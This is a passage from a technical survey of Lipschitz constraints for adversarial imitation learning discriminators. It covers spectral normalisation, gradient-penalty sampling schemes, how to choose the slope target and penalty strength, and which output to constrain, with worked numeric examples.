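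One round per update was enough in Miyato and colleagues' experiments, because the weights change only slightly between updates and the old u is a good starting point for the new matrix. The estimate can be below the true value but never above it, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. In the example, stopping after the first round would give a norm of 3/2.864, or about 1.05. Miyato and colleagues measured norms between about 1 and 1.05 for most layers during training, though two of the larger layers were off by more than 0.1 at the start.

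These errors multiply across layers. Three layers with a spectral norm of 1.05 each allow a Lipschitz constant of up to 1.16, so the bound of 1 is only approximate, though this is unlikely to matter in practice. The vector u is worth saving with the weights so that a resumed run does not restart from a random vector.

A discriminator needs convolutional layers if its input is a camera image, and these layers add another approximation. Miyato and colleagues flatten the filters into an ordinary matrix and normalise that matrix. The norm of the convolution differs from the matrix's norm by a factor that depends on the stride and padding.

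An implementation of spectral normalisation should divide by the largest singular value, not the largest eigenvalue. Orsini and colleagues describe it as division by the highest eigenvalue, although they refer to Miyato and colleagues for the details. The two values are equal for the symmetric matrix above, but they can differ for other matrices. The matrix [[0, 10], [0, 0]] has no eigenvalue other than zero, yet it stretches the vector (0, 1) by a factor of 10. Most weight matrices are not square, so they have no eigenvalues.

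### How loose the bound can be

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by diag(1, 0.1) and the second multiplies the result by diag(0.1, 1). Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. But together the two layers multiply each coordinate by 0.1, so the true constant is 0.1. It is still 0.1 with a ReLU between the layers.

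The product bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several upper bounds and finds the product the least accurate. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product is also loose because it holds for any activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it does not use the fact that the slope of a ReLU, for example, always lies between 0 and 1.

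Computing the true Lipschitz constant instead is not generally practical. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that with three layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

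A lower bound is easy to obtain, though. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) evaluates the network's slope at a finite set of data points, and the largest value found cannot exceed the true constant. If a spectrally normalised discriminator has a bound of 1 but its largest measured slope is 0.05, the constraint is much tighter in practice than the bound suggests.

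The gap can be small. In *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a safety monitor for imitation policies uses a spectrally normalised value function with a theoretical Lipschitz bound of 2.5. Small perturbations of 10,000 random state-action pairs produced a steepest change of 2.31. A sample like this cannot prove that the bound holds, but the true constant must be at least 2.31, so the bound is at most about 8% too high.

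### What the constraint costs in expressiveness

Even without such misalignment, the constraint excludes some simple functions. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove that a network must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, its activations are monotonic, elementwise and 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. A ReLU passes on the gradient only when its input is positive, so a ReLU network can keep a gradient of length 1 only if every unit that affects the output is always active, which makes the network linear.

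This excludes the absolute value function, which matters for imitation. If the expert's data are at x = 0 and the policy's data lie on both sides of it, the best 1-Lipschitz score is -|x|. An unconstrained ReLU network can represent |x| by adding two hidden units, max(x, 0) and max(-x, 0). Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so spectral normalisation divides each by √2 and the network outputs |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope.

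Anil and colleagues propose a different activation, GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units and sets none of them to zero. Sorting only rearranges the gradient's entries, so the gradient's length stays the same. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value within the constraint. The first layer computes x/√2 and -x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer divides their difference by √2 to give |x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1. Tanielian, Sangnier and Biau (2020), in *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, prove that GroupSort networks can represent any Lipschitz function made of linear pieces. According to *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), a suitably built 1-Lipschitz residual network with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, so ReLU itself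 is not the obstacle.

Anil and colleagues also criticise spectral normalisation for controlling only the largest singular value. The others can be much smaller, which makes the gradient shrink as it passes through the layers. They prefer matrices whose singular values are all 1. Miyato and colleagues tested a penalty that pushes the weights towards this condition and found it about equal to spectral normalisation on one small image dataset. The penalty did worse when they widened the last hidden layer, possibly because it forces the discriminator to use every feature, including irrelevant ones.

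The two groups had different aims. An accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance needs a slope of 1 almost everywhere, but an imitation reward only has to rise enough towards the expert for the policy to learn from it. In imitation, the loss of slope in a ReLU network mainly affects the reward's scale, which is easier to correct than the choice of activation.

### The scale factor and the last layer

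Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by K gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most K. With K = 2, the ReLU network in the previous example recovers |x| exactly, although it could now have a slope of up to 2 elsewhere.

With a cross-entropy loss, K also limits how confident the discriminator can be. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the constraint caps the steepness of the logit at K. The last column compares the slope of the reward -log(1-D) at the expert with its slope at the policy.

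| K | D at the expert | D at the policy | Loss | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 22,000 |

A small K keeps the reward informative for the policy's samples, but makes nearby points hard for the discriminator to separate. With K = 1, the logits of two state-action pairs 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1, even if one is a successful grasp and the other a near miss. In high dimensions, the same K is less restrictive for typical pairs because they are farther apart. If all 393 inputs of the humanoid discriminator have a standard deviation of 1, two state-action pairs drawn independently are about 28 apart, so their logits can differ by up to 28.

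*TAIL-Safe* compares constants of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 and reports that 2.5 worked best. The value function underfitted when the constant was below 2, while a high constant led to oscillation. These results show that 1 is not always the best choice, but they don't suggest a constant for a discriminator, because they come from a value function with its own input scale. Orsini and colleagues found spectral normalisation to be the best regulariser overall by a small margin, but they used a constant of 1 for every matrix, so their comparison does not show whether a larger one would have done better.

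K can also be learned. Miyato and colleagues gave each normalised layer its own trainable multiplier. The multipliers remove the bound, so they added a gradient penalty. The combination raised the inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 6.68 to 7.20 on a standard convolutional network, but made almost no difference on a residual network. With a cross-entropy loss and no penalty, a learned multiplier would be risky, because training can lower the loss on separable data just by increasing the multiplier.

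The same argument applies to the last layer. Its weight matrix is a single row, whose largest singular value is its length. If an implementation normalises only the hidden layers, the features still change gradually with the input, but the Lipschitz constant of the logit can be as large as the row's length, which has no limit. Miyato and colleagues normalise every layer, including the last. When that proves too restrictive, multiplying the normalised output by a fixed K is safer than leaving the last layer unconstrained, because the Lipschitz bound is then known.

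### Cost and reach compared with a gradient penalty

Miyato and colleagues compare spectral normalisation with the main alternative, a gradient penalty, on how much computation each needs and where in the input space the constraint holds.

To evaluate the gradient penalty, the training algorithm computes the discriminator's gradient with respect to its input, which takes an extra forward and backward pass, and then differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Spectral normalisation uses power iteration, which needs only two matrix-vector products per layer, whatever the batch size. An ordinary training step with a batch of 256 needs roughly 768 such products per layer, counting both passes, so power iteration adds well under 1% to the computation. Miyato and colleagues found that spectral normalisation was significantly faster than a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty on small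 images, and took about as long as an unconstrained GAN on somewhat larger ones.

The reduction in computation probably matters less in imitation. Orsini and colleagues' best discriminator had one hidden layer of 64 units, so even doubling its computation would likely add little to the time spent simulating the robot and training the policy.

A more important difference is where the two constraints apply. A gradient penalty acts at points that depend on the current generator, and Miyato and colleagues argue that this can make the constraint unstable as the generator changes. In imitation, the policy can enter a region that no earlier penalty point covered, and the discriminator must immediately give a reward there. A spectrally normalised discriminator cannot spike suddenly in that region, although its reward may still be wrong.

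Their experiments are consistent with this argument but do not test it in isolation. With high learning rates or momentum, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty failed to produce good images while spectral normalisation continued to work, but the two set-ups also used different losses. With the same cross-entropy loss for both and the best settings for each, the inception scores were 7.42 for spectral normalisation and 6.93 for the penalty, compared with 6.41 for weight clipping. These results are all for images, where the generator receives the discriminator's gradient directly.

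There is less evidence of this kind from imitation learning. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports, without statistical tests, that spectral normalisation of the discriminator seemed to improve stability and performance, but that also normalising the value network made no noticeable difference.

One clear advantage of a gradient penalty, which Miyato and colleagues acknowledge, is that it acts on the slope of the whole function rather than on each layer separately, so it avoids the looseness of the product bound. The two diagonal layers from the earlier example together have a true slope of 0.1. A penalty would let them become steeper, while spectral normalisation already treats them as at the limit.

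## Constraining the gradient with a penalty

A gradient penalty leaves the weights free and adds a term to the discriminator's loss that grows when the function has the wrong slope:

discriminator loss + λ · E[(‖∇f(x)‖ - k)²]

Here f is the logit or the probability D, and the average is over input points x drawn from a chosen distribution. The remaining choices are where to sample x, the target slope k, whether to penalise slopes below k as well as above it, and the penalty strength λ.

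Gulrajani and colleagues introduced the penalty to replace weight clipping in Wasserstein GANs, and SAM and DAC combined it with the cross-entropy loss. Unlike spectral normalisation, the penalty is a soft constraint, so the discriminator's gradient norm can exceed k wherever a steeper slope lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty.

### Computing the penalty

In the original version, each discriminator update has five steps:

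1. Draw a batch of expert pairs and an equally large batch of policy pairs. In off-policy training, the policy pairs come from the replay buffer.
2. Match the two batches one to one at random. For each match, draw a number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and form the point x̂ = ε · x_expert + (1 - ε) · x_policy.
3. Compute f at each x̂ and differentiate it with respect to x̂. This gives one gradient vector per point.
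4. Take the length of each vector, subtract k and square the result. Average over the batch and multiply by λ.
5. Add this to the classification loss, which uses the original pairs and not the interpolated points. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

The simplest example is a linear function, f(x) = w·x with w = (3, 4). Its gradient is w at every x, so the penalty is the same wherever we sample. The length of w is 5, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 10 × (5 - 1)² = 160 for k = 1 and 10 × 5² = 250 for k = 0.

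The derivative of the penalty with respect to w is 2λ(‖w‖ - k)w/‖w‖, which is (48, 64) for k = 1 and (60, 80) for k = 0. One step of gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 0.01, changes w to (2.52, 3.36) for k = 1 and (2.4, 3.2) for k = 0. The length of w falls from 5 to 4.2 and 4 respectively, and its direction stays the same. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so the penalty also changes the function's shape.

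The two targets have opposite effects when the slope is between 0 and 1. If w = (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5 and the penalty is 2.5 for both values of k, but k = 1 lengthens w and k = 0 shortens it. A one-sided penalty with k = 1 replaces ‖∇f(x)‖ - k with max(0, ‖∇f(x)‖ - k), so it is zero here and does not change w.

Step 5 differentiates a quantity that is already a derivative, so the software has to keep the computation from step 3 in memory. In PyTorch, this requires `create_graph=True`. Without it, the penalty still appears in the logged loss but does not affect the weights.

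Implementations usually compute all the gradients in step 3 at once by differentiating the sum of the outputs. This is correct only if each output depends on its own input alone, and batch normalisation makes each output depend on the other samples in the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues therefore left batch normalisation out of the discriminator and recommended layer normalisation, which uses only one sample's activations at a time.

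Blondé and colleagues found that normalising the discriminator's state input online mostly hurt performance, and they present this as agreement with Gulrajani and colleagues. But the cause may be different. Blondé and colleagues normalise with statistics from the whole history of observations, not just the current batch, so the outputs in a batch do not depend on each other in the same way. The harm seems more likely to come from drift in the input scale, which changes what a given k means.

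### Lines between expert and policy data

Sampling on straight lines comes from the theory of the Wasserstein discriminator. Suppose we match generated points to real points to minimise the total distance between them. Gulrajani and colleagues proved that the optimal discriminator has a slope of 1 along the line joining each matched pair. Enforcing a slope everywhere is intractable, so their method, WGAN-GP, enforces it only on lines between the two datasets.

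The proof applies to points matched by the shortest total distance, but the algorithm matches them at random. The result also does not extend to the cross-entropy loss, so it gives no theoretical reason to prefer k = 1 in SAM or DAC.

The penalty worked well for images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images, always with λ = 10. WGAN-GP reached an inception score above 5 with 189 of them, and a standard GAN did so with 42. These two methods also differ in their loss, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled comparison, which used the Wasserstein loss and the same optimiser throughout, training converged faster and to a better score with the penalty than with weight clipping.

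*Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that the interpolated points can be far from the real data early in training. A rough calculation suggests that this matters in imitation. Two unrelated humanoid pairs are typically a distance of 28 apart, so only about 1 in 28 interpolated points lies within a distance of 1 of the expert pair at the end of its line, where narrow peaks would form. This share grows as the policy approaches the expert. In off-policy training, some lines also lead to behaviour that the policy stopped producing long ago.

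Many interpolated points are physically impossible. For example, a walking robot's foot may be below the floor halfway between two poses. This does no direct harm, because the penalty uses only the slope at the point, not a label. But interpolation can affect the artificial state that DAC adds after the end of an episode. Orsini and colleagues mark this state with an extra input that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so interpolating between it and an ordinary state gives a fraction. The penalty then also limits how far the reward for ending an episode can differ from the reward for continuing, which might weaken the correction for survival bias.

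### Noise around the data

A second scheme, DRAGAN, samples near the real data. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues introduced it in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) after studying mode collapse, in which a generator produces almost the same output whatever its random input. They noticed that when this happened, the discriminator often had sharp gradients around some real data points. DRAGAN adds random noise δ to a real sample x and penalises the discriminator's slope at x + δ.

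They arrived at the final form in three stages. The first version used k = 0 and made training more stable, but if λ was too large, the discriminator could give a real sample and its noisy copy the same probability of being real. The second version penalised only slopes above a threshold. They then settled on the two-sided form (‖∇D(x + δ)‖ - k)² for practical optimisation reasons.

The two-sided form assumes that a slightly perturbed sample is usually no longer realistic, so the discriminator should score it differently. Kodali and colleagues consider this true of images, but it is less convincing for imitation, where a motor torque 1% larger than the expert's is often just as good.

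*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) contrasts the reasons behind the two methods. WGAN-GP imposes a property of the optimal Wasserstein discriminator. DRAGAN treats training as a repeated game and adds the penalty as a regulariser, which algorithms for such games use to keep a player's long-run losses low. This reasoning does not depend on the Wasserstein objective, so DRAGAN suits a cross-entropy discriminator more naturally.

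The effect of this scheme depends largely on the size of the noise. *Synthetic Magnetic Resonance Images with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) draws noise values between zero and half the data's standard deviation. Blondé and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a variance of 10, which they attribute to DRAGAN. They also test a reversed scheme, NAGARD, which adds the same noise to the policy's data instead of the expert's.

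### Expert data alone

The simplest scheme, known as the R1 penalty, uses the real samples without noise and sets k = 0. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) proposed it in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, which examines whether training converges once the generator is close to the data.

Their example has only two parameters. All real data are at 0, the generator produces a single point θ, and the logit is ψx, so ψ is the discriminator's slope. If θ = 1, the discriminator learns a negative slope, which pushes the generator left, toward 0. The slope keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots, and the same thing happens from the other side. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, with infinitely small training steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two parameters circle the solution θ = ψ = 0 forever.

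The R1 penalty adds λψ² to the discriminator's loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the training dynamics near the solution become

dθ/dt = ψ/2 and dψ/dt = -θ/2 - 2λψ

The new term, -2λψ, acts like friction. The eigenvalues of this system are -λ ± √(λ² - 1/4). Without a penalty they are ±i/2, so θ and ψ oscillate without decaying. For any λ above zero their real parts are negative, so both parameters shrink to zero. Convergence is fastest at λ = 0.5, where both eigenvalues are -0.5. At λ = 10, one of them is about -0.0125, so convergence is 40 times slower. The penalty then keeps the slope so close to zero that the generator hardly moves.

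A target of k = 1 instead pushes the discriminator's slope away from zero near the solution, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator should be flat. Mescheder and colleagues show that neither WGAN-GP nor DRAGAN always converges in this example. Training does converge with k = 0, whether the penalty uses only real data or only generated data. They extend the proof to more general GANs, including those whose data lie on thin surfaces, as long as training starts close enough to the solution. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) derives the same result for a loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs.

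A policy does not receive the discriminator's gradient, but in a simple case it would still circle the solution in the same way. Suppose the task lasts one step, x is the action, and the policy samples actions from a narrow range around θ. Under the reward -log(1-D), the expected policy gradient near the solution is also about ψ/2. The analysis does not cover the value function and replay buffer that longer tasks add, both of which respond with a delay.

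The result is also local, since it applies to the end of training and not to a policy that is still far from the expert. A penalty at the demonstrations flattens any peaks there, but it does not directly prevent the reward from being flat around the policy. Motion priors for animated characters use this variant, but neither Blondé and colleagues nor Orsini and colleagues tested it. In their experiments with k = 0, they sampled points on lines between expert and policy data.

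### Comparing the sampling schemes

The four schemes differ in whether the sampled region follows the policy as it learns:

| Scheme | Sampled points | Usual k | Region follows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | Lines between expert and policy data | 1 | Yes |
| DRAGAN | Expert data plus noise | 1 | No |
| NAGARD | Policy data plus noise | 1 | Yes |
| R1 | Expert data | 0 | No |

Blondé and colleagues compared the first three in off-policy imitation, with k = 1, λ = 10 and 48 hours of training per run. All three did much better than no penalty on almost every task. The interpolating penalty gave the highest returns on all but the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum. It was also steadier late in training, when returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fluctuated after peaking under the two noise schemes.

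They explain the difference by where each scheme smooths the reward. DRAGAN smooths it in every direction around the expert's data, while the interpolating penalty smooths it only in the directions towards the policy's data. In their view, this creates a path of gradually increasing rewards from the policy to the expert, like a curriculum that adapts to the learner. The path gets shorter as the policy improves, so the penalty concentrates on the region that still matters. The noise schemes keep the noise the same size throughout, so late in training they mostly penalise points the policy will never visit again.

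The size of the noise makes this explanation hard to test. A variance of 10 is a standard deviation of 3.2, but Blondé and colleagues clip observations to the range from -5 to 5. Even if an observation is in the middle of this range, the noise pushes each coordinate outside it about 11% of the time. HalfCheetah's state has 17 coordinates, so at least 87% of the noisy points have a coordinate that no real observation could have. Ant's state has 111 coordinates, so practically all of its noisy points have one.

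The experiment therefore compared smoothing along the path with smoothing mostly in places where there are no data, rather than with smoothing around the expert. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that the noise is large and that the regions for DRAGAN and NAGARD virtually overlap, and this is how they explain why the two gave similar results. A run with noise of, say, a tenth of the data's standard deviation would show whether the direction of smoothing matters or the noise was too large.

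Another difficulty with the idea of a path is that limiting the slope prevents a sudden jump but does not guarantee a gradual rise. Blondé and colleagues apply the penalty to D, which can rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 without its slope exceeding 1. If the line is much longer, D can be flat along the rest of it. Only the two-sided penalty discourages flat stretches, yet the one-sided penalty performed about equally well.

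It is also unclear which runs used spectral normalisation. The paper's appendix lists it as the default for every discriminator layer, but it would keep the slope of D below about 1/4, and the measurements without a penalty imply slopes well above 1. It was therefore probably switched off in at least those runs. In any run where it was on, a one-sided penalty with k = 1 would have had no effect.

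Interpolation is still the best-supported choice for off-policy imitation. The results are a good reason to avoid very large noise, but they do not rule out small noise or the R1 penalty.

### The target slope and the strength

The effects of k and λ depend on each other. We can see this in the earlier one-dimensional example, where the expert's data are at 0, the policy's data are at 1 and the logit is s(0.5 - x). The table gives the steepness s that minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the logit's slope:

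| λ | s with k = 0 | s with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.59 | 4.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With k = 1, the slope stays close to 1 once λ is at least 1, so the exact value of λ matters little beyond that point. With k = 0, the slope keeps falling towards zero as λ grows. At λ = 10, D is 0.503 at the expert and 0.497 at the policy, so the reward is almost constant. λ must therefore be chosen more carefully when k = 0.

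Blondé and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid search. With k = 0, the policy performed poorly unless λ was very small, whereas with k = 1, small values of λ gave worse results. They also tested a one-sided penalty with k = 1, increasing λ tenfold at each step from 0.001 to 10. Returns generally rose with λ and were highest at λ = 10, the largest value they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have done better.

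Orsini and colleagues reached somewhat different conclusions. They tried k = 0 and k = 1 with λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, and chose the other settings at random. About one in eight of the 25,334 configurations per task in their main experiment used a gradient penalty, which gives roughly 530 runs per task for each combination of k and λ. Their conclusions therefore depend much less on any one set of values for the other settings.

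A penalty strength of λ = 1 worked best overall. A target of k = 1 was slightly better in most environments, but k = 0 was significantly better at hammering a nail with human demonstrations. They list k = 0 among their best settings, presumably because the large gain on this task outweighed small losses elsewhere. They suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to the peculiarities of human demonstrations, which might explain why a flatter reward helped. But they do not report a similar advantage for k = 0 on door opening, their other task with human data, so this is weak evidence for using k = 0 with human demonstrations in general.

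The λ values from the two papers are not comparable, because Blondé and colleagues penalise the slope of D and Orsini and colleagues penalise the slope of the logit. The slope of D is at most a quarter of the logit's, and the ratio changes with D. The formula in Orsini and colleagues' appendix contains D, but they write below it that their implementation uses the logit.

This difference does not explain why k = 0 worked so much better for Orsini and colleagues. With k = 0 and the same λ, a penalty on D is at most a sixteenth as large as one on the logit, so it should have been less restrictive, not more. The scale of the inputs or the learning algorithm may have contributed. Anyone who copies a value of λ should also copy the penalised output and the input normalisation, and still try values ten times smaller and larger.

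### One-sided and two-sided penalties

A one-sided penalty matches the definition of a Lipschitz constraint more closely than a two-sided one, because the constraint limits how steep a function can be but not how flat. With k = 0 the two penalties are identical, because a gradient's length is never negative.

Gulrajani and colleagues chose the two-sided penalty because it did slightly better in early experiments, though they did not investigate this fully. They argue that it is unlikely to constrain the discriminator too much, since the optimal Wasserstein discriminator has a slope of 1 almost everywhere on the data.

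This argument does not apply to cross-entropy. When the policy matches the expert, the correct logit is zero everywhere. A two-sided penalty with k = 1 and λ = 10 adds 10 to the loss of this discriminator. The discriminator can reduce the penalty only by creating a slope where the policy and expert do not differ, and the policy would then follow that slope away from the expert.

In practice, the choice between the one-sided and two-sided penalties seems to matter little. Blondé and colleagues compared them in 48-hour runs and found similar results overall. They conclude that an upper limit on the slope is sufficient, but they kept the two-sided version as their default because the one-sided version brought no improvement. In the one-dimensional example, both versions give the same slopes for k = 1, because the cross-entropy loss always pushes s above 1. They can differ only where the discriminator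 would otherwise be flatter than k. For a cross-entropy discriminator with k = 1, the one-sided version is easier to justify because it never penalises a flat reward.

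## Choosing which output and which input scale to constrain

One can limit the slope of any of three outputs of a cross-entropy discriminator: the probability D, the logit h or the learned reward. A limit of 1 on one does not imply a limit of 1 on the others. Weight clipping and spectral normalisation act on the layers before the sigmoid, so they always constrain the logit, but a gradient penalty can act on any of the three. Blondé and colleagues penalise the gradient of D, while Orsini and colleagues penalise the gradient of the logit, so k = 1 sets a different constraint in each paper.

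### How the slopes are related

The derivative of the sigmoid is D(1-D), so ‖∇D‖ = D(1-D)‖∇h‖. The slopes of the three usual rewards follow from the chain rule:

- The slope of -log(1-D) is ‖∇D‖/(1-D), which equals D‖∇h‖.
- The slope of log D is ‖∇D‖/D, which equals (1-D)‖∇h‖.
- The slope of the logit is ‖∇D‖/(D(1-D)), which is just ‖∇h‖.

The table gives the steepest slope each reward can have at a given D, first if ‖∇D‖ is at most k and then if ‖∇h‖ is at most k:

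| D | -log(1-D), with ‖∇D‖ ≤ k | log D, with ‖∇D‖ ≤ k | h, with ‖∇D‖ ≤ k | -log(1-D), with ‖∇h‖ ≤ k | log D, with ‖∇h‖ ≤ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01k | 100k | 101k | 0.01k | 0.99k |
| 0.10 | 1.1k | 10k | 11k | 0.1k | 0.9k |
| 0.50 | 2k | 2k | 4k | 0.5k | 0.5k |
| 0.90 | 10k | 1.1k | 11k | 0.9k | 0.1k |
| 0.99 | 100k | 1.01k | 101k | 0.99k | 0.01k |

If the logit is k-Lipschitz, all three rewards have a slope of at most k everywhere. If only D is k-Lipschitz, none of their slopes is bounded over the whole range of D. Even at D = 0.5, constraining D allows each reward to be four times as steep as constraining the logit with the same k.

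The difference is greatest near the demonstrations, where peaks form. Suppose D is 1 at an expert pair and falls by 1 per unit of distance, so D is 1-Lipschitz. At distance δ from the pair, D = 1 - δ and the reward -log(1-D) is -log δ. The reward is 0.69 at a distance of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.01, so it has a narrow peak even though D satisfies the constraint. If the logit were 1-Lipschitz instead, the reward could change by at most 0.1 over the last 0.1 of distance.

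A penalty on D also has little effect where the sigmoid saturates. In the earlier one-dimensional example with s = 20, the logit's slope is 20 everywhere, but D's slope at the expert is only 0.0009. An R1 penalty with λ = 10, which is applied only at the demonstrations, would add 4,000 to the loss if it used the logit and 0.000008 if it used D. The R1 penalty should therefore use the logit. The problem is smaller for interpolated points, because D's slope is above 1 on 29% of the line between the expert and the policy. This may be another reason interpolation did better than very large noise in Blondé and colleagues' comparison.

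A two-sided penalty on D also has a drawback on long lines. D can rise by only 1 in total, so it can keep a slope of 1 all along a long line only by repeatedly rising and falling or by sloping across the line, and neither would help the policy find the expert.

These are good reasons to penalise the logit, but limiting its slope does not guarantee a useful reward. Over a distance of 28, which is typical for two unrelated humanoid pairs, a 1-Lipschitz logit can rise from -14 at the policy to 14 at the expert. The slope of the reward -log(1-D) at the policy is then less than a millionth. For this reward, k has to be small enough for the distance between the two datasets, or the reward will be nearly flat around the policy.

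### Why log D did badly

Blondé and colleagues explain why log D is a poor reward by looking at how steep each reward can be when D is constrained. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's data, so D is close to 0 there. The slope of -log(1-D) is then at most about k, and this limit rises to 2k as the policy improves and D approaches one half. They compare this to training wheels that gradually come off. The slope of log D has no limit near D = 0, where a smooth reward matters most for an untrained policy.

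This explanation depends on penalising D rather than the logit. If the logit is k-Lipschitz, the slope of log D never exceeds k. Near D = 0, it can be close to k while the slope of -log(1-D) is close to zero, so log D would give an untrained policy the stronger signal. The explanation also covers only the values of D on the policy's data. At the demonstrations, D is close to 1 early in training, and penalising D leaves the slope of -log(1-D) unbounded there.

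A reward with no limit on its slope is not necessarily steep in practice. For log D to have a slope of 100 at D = 0.01, the logit needs a slope of about 101 at that point. Measuring the reward's slope on the policy's data during the first updates would show whether it becomes this steep.

The experiment compared -log(1-D) with the logit, which is the sum of log D and -log(1-D), so it did not test log D alone. The argument also applies to the logit, because a k-Lipschitz D allows it a slope of up to k/(D(1-D)), which has no limit as D approaches zero. Survival bias could also explain the result. The artificial final state that Blondé and colleagues used in all their experiments should have reduced this bias, but the smaller gap on HalfCheetah suggests that some of it remained.

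Orsini and colleagues' results fit the view that it matters which output is constrained. With the artificial final state and demonstrations from trained policies, log D was only marginally worse than the logit, while -log(1-D) fell behind on Humanoid and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. Their gradient penalty and spectral normalisation both constrain the logit, so none of the three rewards could become very steep in runs that used either. However, many of their runs used other regularisers or none, and much else differed between their study and that of Blondé and colleagues. Repeating the latter's comparison with the penalty on the logit would be a cleaner test.

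Orsini and colleagues also suggest why -log(1-D) did better with human demonstrations. With a perfect discriminator, the logit reward makes the policy minimise a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the policy visits any state that the expert never visits. The reward -log(1-D) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed log 2. Some of the human demonstrations were longer than the policy's 200-step episodes, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence penalises such a mismatch less severely. Making the logit Lipschitz should reduce the problem, because the logit can then fall only gradually with distance from the expert's data.

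Constraining the logit does not help with every reward formula. Orsini and colleagues also tested the FAIRL reward, -h·exp(h), where h is the logit. Its slope is |1 + h|·exp(h) times the logit's, so at h = 4 it is 273 times as steep. This reward did much worse than the others, mainly with off-policy algorithms, and they suspect the exponential term is the cause. Clipping large values improved its performance significantly.

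### The logit as a reward

In the one-dimensional example, a move from x = 1 to x = 0.9 increases the reward -log(1-D) by only 0.0003 when s = 20. If the reward is the logit s(0.5 - x) instead, the same move increases it by 2.0 when s = 20 and by 0.2 when s = 2. For any value of s, the logit reward is equally steep at the policy and at the expert, so it has no flat region.

The remaining difficulty is that the reward's scale drifts during training. With γ = 0.99, as s grows from 2 to 20, the value of staying at x = 1 falls from -100 to -1,000, and the gradient that the value function passes to the policy becomes ten times larger. Blondé and colleagues, for example, clip the norm of the policy's gradient at 40, which might affect training rarely or constantly depending on the reward's scale.

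The constraint therefore keeps the -log(1-D) reward from becoming flat in the policy's region, and keeps the scale of the logit reward from growing without limit. However, a real logit is not a straight line, and an overfitted one can have both flat regions and peaks. The constraint limits only the peaks.

### Wasserstein scores as rewards

A Wasserstein discriminator has no sigmoid, and its score f can serve directly as the reward. The penalty then acts on the reward itself, so there is no need to choose which output to constrain. Xu, Li and Yu (2020) point out in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that such a method only approximates the Wasserstein distance, because no class of networks contains all 1-Lipschitz functions.

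Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) justify this reward theoretically in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning can look for the reward function that most favours the expert over the policy. If the search covers all 1-Lipschitz functions, the largest possible gap in expected reward between the two is the Wasserstein distance, by the same duality that the Wasserstein GAN uses. The learned reward is the function that achieves this gap.

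Their method, WAIL, does not use a gradient penalty. It takes an expert pair y and a policy pair x, and adds a penalty if the difference between their scores exceeds the distance d(x, y):

penalty = max(0, f(y) - f(x) - d(x, y))² / (4ε)

If the pairs are 2 apart and their scores differ by 5, the excess is 3 and the penalty is 9/(4ε). A smaller ε makes the constraint stricter. This penalty avoids the second differentiation that a gradient penalty needs, but it only limits the total rise in score between the two pairs. If they are 10 apart, the score can jump by 10 anywhere between them without penalty, unless other samples lie close to the jump.

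Xiao and colleagues tested WAIL on nine control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. WAIL approached expert performance on all nine with one demonstration, while GAIL needed more than 80 demonstrations on Reacher. On Humanoid, WAIL did somewhat worse with more demonstrations, which the researchers attribute to variation in the expert's behaviour.

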